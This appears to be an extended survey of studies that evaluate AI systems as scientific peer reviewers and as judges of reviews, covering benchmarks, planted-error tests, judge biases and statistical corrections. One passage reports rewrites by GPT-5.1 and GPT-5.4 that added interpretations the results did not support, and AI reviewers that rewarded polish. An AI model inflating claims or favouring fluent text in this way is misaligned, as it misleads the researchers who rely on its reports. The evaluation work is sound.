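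### PeerReview Bench

Spending 469 hours on every new model is impractical, so Kim and colleagues turned their data into PeerReview Bench, an automatic test on 78 of the papers. A model judge applies the same three questions to each item in a new review. Precision is the share of items the judge rates fully positive. Recall is the share of the humans' fully positive items that the new review also contains, and F1 combines the two as before.

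| Model | Items per review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 4.2 | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |

Kim and colleagues see a lot of room for improvement in these scores, but the test itself causes part of the shortfall. If the human reviewers made ten fully positive points about a paper, a review with four items could hardly cover more than four of them. A good point that no human reviewer raised doesn't count towards recall.

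The judge also gave much higher ratings than the scientists did. It rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's items fully positive, while the scientists accepted 60.0%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures are 75.5% and 53.1%, but for Gemini 3.0 Pro they are almost equal. The judge and the scientists rated different reviews, so the comparison is rough. Still, a precision of 90% on this test doesn't mean that specialists would accept 90% of the items.

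The benchmark gives mixed evidence on whether a higher limit would hurt the models. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 fifteen items instead of five, it wrote 7.4 on average. Its precision stayed about the same (95.5%), and its recall rose to 42.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 71.5% with the five-item limit but 57.6% in OpenAIReview, a different reviewing program that produced 18.6 comments per paper.

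The website for Kim and colleagues' reviewing tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, mixes up two of these results. Its *Expert Annotation Study* presents a precision of 95.5% together with an average of 4.7 items, but in the paper the 95.5% is for GPT-5.4 with the higher limit and the 4.7 items are for Claude Opus 4.7.

### How much the reviewers overlap

Kim and colleagues also compared every item in one review with every item in the other reviews of the same paper. According to their introduction, 21.0% of the pairs from two different models made the same criticism, compared with 3.1% of the pairs from two different humans. Their detailed results give slightly different figures for these comparisons, 20.9% and 3.4%. For pairs from a human and a model, the figure was 5.1%.

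The human figure is quite uncertain. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and in a check against 164 pairs labelled by people, it wrongly matched 3.2% of the pairs that differed and missed 12.9% of the true matches. Kim and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

true share = (measured share − 0.032) / 0.84

For two human reviewers, the measured share was 6.0%, so the correction removes almost half of it. The 95% interval runs from 0% to 7.7%. None of the 164 pairs came from two human reviewers, so the error rates may not apply to such pairs.

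The sixfold difference also exaggerates how much more the models repeat one another, because longer reviews produce more pairs that don't match. To correct for this, we can multiply the share of matching pairs by the number of items in the other review. A model's item has about 0.209 × 4.2 = 0.9 matches in another model's review, and a human's item has about 0.034 × 8.8 = 0.3 matches in another human's, so the models overlap about three times as much as humans do. Some of the remaining difference may come from giving all three models the same instructions and asking only for the most important problems. Human reviewers might also have agreed more often if they had named only their five most serious concerns.

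The overlap still limits what a panel of models can find. Together, three models commented on 83.0% of the parts of the paper that humans had criticised, but made fewer than half of the humans' criticisms. They did better on the best human criticisms, the fully positive ones, but still made only 59.2% of them.

Replacing one of three human reviewers with a single model, however, would hardly reduce the variety of criticisms. One model covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, about the same share as another human covered (25.8%). About a quarter of the models' items (26.0%) matched nothing that any human had raised. Of these, 81.8% were correct and 48.1% were fully positive, which is one new and fully positive criticism for every two model reviews.

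### What the models get wrong

The scientists could add comments to their ratings, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses of the model reviews into 16 groups. The five largest groups contain almost three quarters of the comments.

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Not knowing what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Demands that are too harsh or outside the paper's scope | 46 |
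| Calling something missing that is in the paper | 37 |
| Repeating what the other models wrote | 28 |
| Vague or long-winded, with no clear request | 24 |

Poor knowledge of a subfield's conventions is the most common problem. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the settings and files that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The physicist who rated this criticism agreed that the material was missing, but explained that research groups at CERN keep it internally and nobody expects authors to release it. Claude Opus 4.5 called the models in an ecology paper weak because their main factors explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The ecologist who rated this said that 36% is impressive in that field.

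Models also inflate minor issues. In a study of bacterial communities, the researchers repeatedly added an invading species during the experiment. GPT-5.2 objected that the invader might have succeeded only because of these repeated additions, and called for a parallel experiment with a single introduction. The scientist found this too harsh because the authors never claimed that their result holds universally. Kim and colleagues estimate that the extra experiment would have roughly doubled the laboratory work. A human reviewer had raised a similar concern but had matched it to what the paper claimed.

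Models also lose track of material in long papers. Claude Opus 4.5's review criticised a study of future air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles there. The manuscript describes a correction for this bias in lines 489 to 496 and gives an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such lapses to details lost when an agent has to summarise what it has read.

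Summarising can't be the only cause. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had a context window of about a million tokens, wrote that a paper on a powerful new brain scanner didn't describe its imaging methods. The paper did describe them, but not under a separate heading, and the scientist thought this had caused the error.

Kim and colleagues write that these three weaknesses account for most of the incorrect items, but the comments don't really establish this. Commenting was optional, and in the first two groups the scientists often agreed with the facts and objected only to how much weight they were given. Such items would normally count as correct but insignificant. There is also no matching list of weaknesses for human reviewers, who make unreasonable demands and overlook passages too.

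The 132 comments on strengths mostly praise work that people find tedious. Scientists mentioned statistical and methodological rigour 45 times and inspecting code 28 times. In a paper on simulating electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 noticed that the formula in the text and the published algorithm described different calculations. No other reviewer, human or model, had checked this.

### Errors planted on purpose

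Expert ratings can show whether a criticism is right, but not how many flaws all the reviewers missed. Planting errors in papers, as the AAAI team also did, can measure this.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. They made three faulty copies of each paper, with up to four errors per copy, and kept one clean copy to count false alarms. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as consistency between sections. They ranged from subtle (a wrong sign in a minor term) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). Three language models judged whether each review had identified each planted error.

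Some models received only a one-sentence request for a referee report, while others received a 978-line prompt with detailed checks. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which has to look up cited papers and verify calculations with software.

| System | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
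| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The last row shows the small model from *OpenReviewer*, whose average rating of papers equaled the human average. It found almost none of the errors, even in its own field, so a model can learn to give human-like scores without learning to check a paper.

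Citation errors were the hardest to find in astrophysics, where GPT-5.5 caught about a fifth of those planted. Skepthical found 46.7% because it had to read the cited papers. Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, could have downloaded them but never did. In machine learning, GPT-5.5, given the long prompt and no way to look anything up, found 57.8% of the citation errors, probably because its training data included much of the literature. Skepthical's overall lead is also fragile, since GPT-5.5 came within two points of it in both fields with a shorter version of the detailed prompt.

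For most systems, Zubeldia and colleagues judged fewer than 10% of the definite objections to the clean papers to be false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Among those from the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Models did most of this checking, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested review systems on papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. Their best configuration, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors in a set of 24 papers. OpenAIReview goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. Without OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors in a single pass. OpenAIReview helped most with false claims and flawed experiments,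 of which it found more than 80%, but hardly helped with small changes to formulas, of which it found 47.3%.

Together, six models running in OpenAIReview found 83.3% of the planted errors. The rest may not all be real errors, because Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and found that two were not errors and five were unclear.

Pooling helped even more in psychology. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, and all eleven systems together found 93. By the pooling formula used earlier, the systems would almost certainly have found all 100 if they had missed errors independently, so they must tend to miss some of the same ones.

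All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the study was preregistered and that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the successful ones, and a careful reviewer would ask whether they had. Models also make the opposite mistake. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often caught them saying that a paper lacked something it contained.

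Systems that make more comments tend to catch more planted errors. The systems that did best in Litvak's test also made more comments, and GPT-5.5 made 50 to 70 per paper. Neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues could measure how many of the other comments were wrong. When OpenAIReview was open to the public, users voted on only 2.5% of its comments, with 407 votes for and 283 against. Nguyen and colleagues used a model to classify the comments with negative votes. It labeled 38.5% as false alarms, 17.3% as trivial and 15.2% as unreasonable requests for detail.

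None of these three tests included human reviewers, so they can't show whether people would have found more errors. Models also wrote or helped write the errors, which may therefore be easy for other models to detect. Nobody knows how closely the mix of errors resembles the mix in real papers.

### Errors that authors admitted

Real errors avoid this problem. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from errors found in withdrawn preprints and on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. The test includes only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged and that a reader could see in the paper itself. It contains 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields. Of these errors, 32 had led to a retraction and 59 to a correction.

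The models of early 2025 found few of the errors. OpenAI's o3 found the most, 21.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.1%. The models also found different errors each time they ran, so o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once in four attempts. In those attempts, it found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

Only 6.1% of the problems o3 reported were on Son and colleagues' list, but the other 94% weren't necessarily false. Most of the papers have only one listed error, so a model that reported it along with nine other genuine mistakes would score 10%. Son and colleagues think unlisted errors are very unlikely, but *To Err Is Human* (2025) suggests otherwise, at least for AI papers. An AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen papers, and people confirmed 263, or more than four per paper. They considered only 86 of the confirmed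 mistakes substantial, so most of what the checker found was true but minor. The checker also found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

Newer models do better on SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science papers. The paper compares this with the original record of 21.1% but notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The older one covers every type of error, including the duplicated images that o3 never found, so the real improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

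The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found only about 12% of the errors Zubeldia and colleagues planted when they asked it for an ordinary referee report. The Google test asked for a detailed error report instead. The papers and errors also differed, but the long prompt alone tripled Gemini's score in astrophysics. So a model that misses an error in an ordinary review may still be able to find it when asked to look for errors.

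### What humans and models criticise

A review can't raise every problem, so it also matters which ones the reviewer chooses. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A third had been accepted for talks, a third accepted for posters, and a third rejected, and the three groups of papers covered similar topics. A program sorted the weaknesses each reviewer named into 14 themes.

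Human and model reviews shared several of the main themes. Criticism that a paper compared its method with too few existing ones was more common in the models' reviews, while human reviewers more often raised the computing time and resources that a method needs. A missing comparison is easy to point out in almost any machine learning paper, and the analysis didn't check which of these criticisms were justified. The concern about computing may come from experience, since a researcher who has tried to run such methods knows which ones need too much time or hardware to be practical.

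All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. The human reviewers rated papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters, but none of the models did. This difference is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the human ratings helped decide which papers got talks.

Nguyen and colleagues found a clearer division between humans and AI systems in reviews of 70 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Human reviewers wrote 39% of the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. The AI systems wrote most of the comments on experiments, claims, mathematics and notation. Participants in the AAAI trial had also complained that the model reviews judged novelty badly. Researchers can't test this part of reviewing by planting errors, because they can't set a right answer to whether an idea is new and worth pursuing.

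## Model judges: where they go wrong and how they are corrected

In *LitReview Arena*, experts ranked the human-written literature reviews above those of all nine AI systems. Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to a language model, Qwen3 235B, and asked it the same five questions. The model ranked the human-written reviews eighth out of ten. The table shows the ratings for overall usefulness.

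| Author of the draft | Rating from experts | Rating from Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 | 1,370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The two columns have separate scales. Qwen3 rated the human drafts 2,180 points below GPT-5.2's. By the rating formula, that gap means a human draft would beat one by GPT-5.2 in about one of every 280,000 matches, while the experts' ratings imply that the human draft would win 78% of the time. The one-in-280,000 figure is too extreme to take literally, but Qwen3 evidently almost never preferred a human draft to one by GPT-5.2.

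Qwen3 ranked the nine AI systems on their reviews almost exactly as the experts did, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. But it was very bad at judging whether any of the systems writes better reviews than people. A developer who tested it only on AI drafts wouldn't have noticed this problem.

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.467 between Qwen3's ranking and the experts' on overall usefulness. (The ratings in the table give 0.64. The difference may arise because the reported figure uses only the experts' votes on the 500 comparisons.) Three other judges had higher correlations: 0.636 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3 is thus an extreme case, but a judge with a fairly high rank correlation can still fail in the same way. A judge that put the AI systems in the experts' order but put the human drafts sixth would still get 0.82.

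On individual votes about overall usefulness, Qwen3 matched the experts 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It received half a point when an expert voted "tie" or "both bad", so it did slightly better than 60.6% on clear decisions. Two experts agreed on 86.1% of such votes, so the question wasn't too subjective to answer. *SciArena* had already tested model judges against expert votes on answers to research questions, and according to Zhao and colleagues, even strong models matched those votes only partially.

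### Why agreement between judges proves little

In *LitReview Arena*, checking one model judge against another, as researchers without enough experts might do, would have been misleading. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, made the same choice as Qwen3 on 74.7% of the votes on overall usefulness, but Qwen3 matched the experts on only 60.6%. The gap is approximate because Zhao and colleagues scored ties differently for the two figures. On research suggestions, the two models agreed with each other much more often than two experts did (73.9% against 55.6%).

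If both models matched the experts 60.6% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.606² + 0.394²). They agreed 74.7% of the time, so they must share many mistakes, perhaps because both favour polished text. Assuming the same 60.6% rate for both, when one model disagreed with the experts, the other did too in about two thirds of cases.

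Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel of judges is worth when its members share errors. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel contains about as much independent information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

separate judges. Ten judges based on small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate and chose the reference answer in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 judges.

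Choosing judges from different companies didn't reduce the errors they shared. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. However, the test used general chatbot answers. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the reference answers, since good judges would all be marked wrong for disagreeing with an incorrect reference. On a second set of pairs, about safety, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68%.

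Other kinds of judging software have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of the disagreement with the labels may come from flaws in the labels themselves, because human raters follow unwritten conventions.

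Models that review papers show a similar pattern. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The 0.15 is weak evidence against the models, since human reviewers hardly agree with one another either (Guo found a correlation of 0.20). Their agreement with each other is stronger evidence. If human reviewers agree so little because a paper's quality is hard to judge, models that agree much more are probably relying on something else they have in common.

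The same paper tests whether human or AI review scores better predict a conference's decisions. It uses 8,015 ICLR 2026 submissions that had at least one human review and at least one that a detection program had classified as AI-written. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Part of the human advantage may come from averaging, because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score.

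### Order, length and polish

Some judges choose a text because of its position. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same item, showing each pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films.

Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed these data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that judges can favour either the first text or the second. In one test run, GPT-3.5 chose the second text nine times out of ten, and in another, Llama chose the first 92% of the time. In a typical run, order alone decided about 40% of the pairs. This bias can make a single comparison unreliable, but it can't explain why Qwen3 rated the human drafts so low in *LitReview Arena*, because the drafts appeared in random order.

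Length is a more plausible cause of a one-sided result, because AI reviews are usually longer. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) finds that length and venue together explain 74% of the gap between a model judge's scores for AI and human reviews. Substance also mattered, since the judge distinguished 33 of 35 test pairs whose texts matched in form but differed in substance.

Most of the evidence on polish comes from models that rate papers, a task similar to rating reviews. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reworded papers in more confident language without changing the science. AI reviewers rated the confident versions higher, often by enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

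An author can exploit this cheaply. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrote a paper once in response to an AI review, without any new experiments. Across 60 papers and several combinations of models and prompts, AI reviewers then raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the results didn't support, and the AI reviewers may have rewarded these as well as the smoother prose.

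### A shared taste for model text

A model judge could favour its own writing (self-preference) or the writing of language models in general. Using a judge from another company would solve the first problem but not the second.

Laurito and colleagues used 100 scientific papers, 109 products and 250 films. For the papers, each model received the full text without the abstract and wrote a new abstract of about the same length. A judge then saw the human abstract and the new one as if they came from different papers, and chose which paper to include in a literature review. Both abstracts described the same paper, so the judge had no good reason to prefer one unless it described the paper better.

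Laurito and colleagues also gave the pairs to people to find out whether the model texts really were better. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written description.

| Item described | Text by GPT-4: people | Text by GPT-4: models | Text by GPT-3.5: people | Text by GPT-3.5: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |
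| Product | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |

The bias is clearest for products, where most people chose the human description and most models didn't. It is weaker for papers, where people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so part of the models' preference may be justified. In the 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues called the result for papers inconclusive. The 17-point difference that remains in the final version depends on only six people per kind of text.

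All five models both wrote and judged, so Żatuchin could separate self-preference from the general taste. The model for this is

share(*i*, *j*) = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ* × [*i* = *j*]

where share(*i*, *j*) is how often judge *j* prefers writer *i*'s text to the human one and *μ* is the average level. The term *a*ᵢ measures how much all judges like writer *i*, and *b*ⱼ how much judge *j* likes model text in general. The bracket is 1 if the judge and the writer are the same model and 0 otherwise, so *γ* is self-preference.

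For paper abstracts, the judges chose their own text 60.5% of the time and other models' text 61.5% of the time, so *γ*, the difference between them, was −1 percentage point. Across papers, products and films, *γ* was +1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would almost certainly have detected a self-preference of five points, but it could have missed a smaller one. Żatuchin has an interest in the result because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculation.

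These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the newer studies that Żatuchin reviews don't find strong self-preference either. Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine rated it lower. Preference for related models may be more consistent. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured text from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, although no judge rated its own output.

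*LitReview Arena*'s results are consistent with this. The judge, Qwen3 235B, was also one of the nine competing AI systems. Among those systems, both Qwen3 and Qwen Deep Research ranked one place higher with the judge than with the experts, which could indicate slight favouritism. But the judge ranked GPT-5.2, another company's model, highest, and placed the human drafts seven places lower than the experts did. A general preference for model text could explain the human drafts' lower rank, which self-preference can't.

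*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model reviewer on whole papers. For each of 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, an AI agent wrote another paper from the same keywords, making up plausible results instead of running experiments. DeepSeek-R1, acting as the reviewer, scored the AI paper higher in 66% of the pairs and the human paper higher in 26%. It would have accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones.

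People then judged 15 pairs in which DeepSeek-R1 had scored the AI paper especially far above the human one. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. This was probably 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements, so the preference for human papers could easily be due to chance. By choosing the pairs with the largest score differences, Li and colleagues also chose the ones where DeepSeek-R1 was most likely to be wrong. The result shows that people didn't share the model's strong preference in these pairs, but it is weak evidence about which papers people would prefer in general.

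Li and colleagues also had a model polish the human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing their content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point gain is almost as large as the average gap between AI and human papers (0.28 points), so wording could account for much of the reviewer's preference. The AI papers were shorter, so the preference can't be explained by length.

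### Reviews that only sound well founded

A judge may also give a high score to a fluent review with little substance. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* describes a test in which GPT-5 received the full manuscript and scored one review at a time from 1 to 7. The test used reviews of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions and 31 *Nature Communications* papers.

| Reviewer | Average score, ICLR | Average score, *Nature Communications* |
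|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Human | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.5 | 3.0 |

GPT-5 gave its own reviews by far the best scores, but those reviews referred to specific figures, tables and sections of the manuscript much more often than the human reviews did. GPT-5 also marked reviews down for lacking such references. It gave Llama 4's reviews, which rarely pointed to a place in the paper, only 2.4 out of 5 for evidence.

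The high scores GPT-5 gave Qwen3-VL's reviews are more suspicious. GPT-5 scored them far above the human reviews, even though Qwen3-VL's ratings barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. Its average rating was 7.95 for accepted papers and 7.86 for rejected ones, while the human reviewers' averages were 5.18 and 3.65. A review with a useless rating can still contain good advice, and no person judged these reviews, so it is unclear how much GPT-5 overrated them.

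GPT-5 also gave nearly all of its own reviews full marks for understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness, so researchers can't use these scores to tell the best of those reviews from the worst. GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human reviews, and this extra length probably raised their coverage scores. The human reviews outscored those of all three models only on conciseness.

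*Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* points out that when a judge doesn't receive the paper being criticized, its scores can't establish whether a criticism is correct.

### What the usual repairs leave unsolved

Showing each pair in both orders is cheap and prevents either text from gaining by its position, but like a random order, it pulls the result towards 50%. If order decides 40% of the pairs and a text wins 70% of the votes overall, it must have won about 83% of the pairs that the judge decided on content:

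0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.70

Researchers can avoid this dilution by separating the pairs in which the judge's choice changed with the order, as King and Worthington did by requiring a review to win in both orders. But a judge that reliably picks the longer or more polished text will pass this test on every pair.

Using a judge from a different model family than the writer removes self-preference. This bias seems to be small, but it can matter more when the judge and writer are closely related. Żatuchin cites a study of medical answers by Philipp and colleagues in which judges favoured related GPT models by 6.6 points and related Gemma models by 11.5. Using a different family doesn't remove the preference for model text that judges share. In Laurito and colleagues' test, judges chose other models' abstracts over human ones as often as they chose their own, so changing the judge would have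 made no difference.

Rewriting both texts in one style can reduce the influence of wording on a model judge. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues in which this reduced self-preference by a third to a half, but when Claude rewrote the human reviews in King and Worthington's study, the reviews' scores hardly changed. The rewriting model may also change the content, as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 did when they added unsupported interpretations to papers, so a person should check at least a sample of the rewrites.

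Rewriting also doesn't change which points a review makes. A judge that favors the same kinds of points as the writing model may still give a human review a lower score for raising an unusual point, even though unusual points may be the most valuable.

Unlike the repairs above, checking each claim against the paper shows whether a review is accurate. Giving the judge the manuscript is not enough, since GPT-5 had it and still gave near-perfect scores to most of its own reviews. The judge has to check the claims one at a time, as in King and Worthington's error count. Even then, a review with ten true but trivial remarks would get a perfect score. Deciding which remarks matter is much harder to automate, since even the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed about it.

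### Calibrating a judge with expert examples

Researchers can also show the judge how experts decided in similar cases. Zhao and colleagues built such a system, LitJudge, from the votes in *LitReview Arena*. For each new comparison, it adds three kinds of material to the prompt:

- up to three earlier comparisons whose drafts have a similar structure, with the experts' votes
- up to three earlier comparisons on similar topics, also with the votes
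- three research gaps taken from human-written drafts, as examples of good suggestions

LitJudge finds drafts with a similar structure by reducing each one to its headings and the first sentences of its paragraphs, and comparing how the paragraphs connect. It does not change the language model, so it works with any judge. The table shows the rank correlation with the experts on overall usefulness.

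| Judge | Without examples | With LitJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.467 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 |

About half of Qwen3's improvement came from having any expert decisions as examples, since the same number of randomly chosen examples raised its correlation to 0.634. The rest came from selecting the examples carefully. LitJudge helped Qwen3 most on research suggestions, where the correlation rose from 0.430 to 0.842, and least on coverage, where it rose from 0.552 to 0.576. In the small biology trial, the correlation on overall usefulness rose from 0.590 to 0.883.

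With ten competitors, a judge can reach a correlation of 0.976 only if it ranks the human drafts first or second, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 with LitJudge didn't repeat Qwen3's mistake. Qwen3 with LitJudge reached 0.792, and at that correlation the human drafts could still rank as low as sixth. A judge's win rate for human drafts against AI drafts would measure how it ranks human drafts better than a correlation over all ten competitors.

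It is also unclear what the judge learns from the examples. Human drafts won 77% of the decisive matches against AI systems, so a judge could agree with the experts much more often just by learning to recognise and prefer human writing. The research gaps in the prompt might help it do so, because they all come from human drafts. Such a judge would choose wrongly whenever an AI system wrote a better review than the experts. Zhao and colleagues could test this with weak human drafts, or with human drafts rewritten by a model.

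A judge calibrated on expert examples can also pick up the experts' tastes. Zhao and colleagues warn that it could favour familiar styles and fashionable topics over unconventional work. They recommend using LitJudge to develop systems and sort drafts, and leaving the final assessment to experts.

### Correcting a win rate with a small expert sample

Instead of changing the judge, researchers can estimate its bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge compares human and model reviews of 2,000 papers and prefers the model's review in 85% of the pairs. Experts then judge a random sample of 100 pairs. In this sample, the judge prefers the model's review in 88% of the pairs and the experts in 55%, so the judge overstates the model's win rate by 33 percentage points. The corrected win rate for all 2,000 pairs is

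85% − (88% − 55%) = 52%

More generally,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all pairs − (judge's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)

The model's apparent overwhelming win is then close to a tie. Angelopoulos and colleagues published the general method, prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites their paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) recommends variants of the method for evaluations with model judges.

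The correction assumes that the judge's average bias is the same in the sample as in all the pairs. This is true, apart from chance differences, if researchers draw the sample at random. It can fail if experts choose papers they know, or if they label only the pairs on which the judge seemed unsure. A correction measured on computer science papers may also be wrong for medical ones.

The correction also requires using the same version of the judge throughout. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* reports a kappa of only 0.14 between different versions of a judge, so the bias of one version is a poor guide to the bias of the next. Because the method treats the experts' votes as the truth, any bias the experts share, such as a liking for long reviews, remains in the corrected figure.

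With 100 expert votes, 52% is still a rough estimate. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

Var(*J*) / *N* + Var(*J* − *E*) / *n*

where *J* and *E* are the judge's and the experts' votes on a pair (1 for the model, 0 for the human), *N* is the number of all pairs and *n* is the size of the sample. The first term is tiny when *N* is 2,000, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the expert sample. It depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual pairs.

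| Estimate | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 85% | 83% to 87% |
| Corrected, fewest possible disagreements | 52% | 43% to 61% |
| Corrected, most possible disagreements | 52% | 39% to 65% |
| Expert votes alone | 55% | 45% to 65% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is almost certainly wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also finds that such uncorrected intervals are too narrow to contain the true value as often as they should. The corrected estimate is hardly more precise than the 100 expert votes alone and can be less precise. A judge that prefers the model's review in 88% of pairs provides little information about which pairs the experts would decide differently.

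Variants of the method deal with this by giving the judge's votes less weight when they predict the experts' votes poorly. In the most favourable version of this example, the 2,000 judge votes would then be worth about 19 additional expert votes. Votes from a judge that predicted expert votes on individual pairs more accurately would be worth many more. Researchers using this method should therefore choose a judge by that accuracy. A constant bias in favour of the model matters less, because the correction removes it.

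The same calculation would change King and Worthington's result much less. If GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all ten pairs that the editors also judged, the correction would lower its rate from 99% to about 85%, though ten manuscripts are far too few for a precise estimate.

Better judges will reduce the number of expert votes that researchers need, but probably not to zero. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves such a limit for rankings. Human preferences are noisy, so even a very accurate judge can't reproduce each person's votes. If the share of comparisons that people judge shrinks towards zero, the estimated win rates become precise more slowly than usual as comparisons accumulate. The correction also applies only to the average, so it can show that experts would prefer about 52% of the model's reviews, but not which ones.
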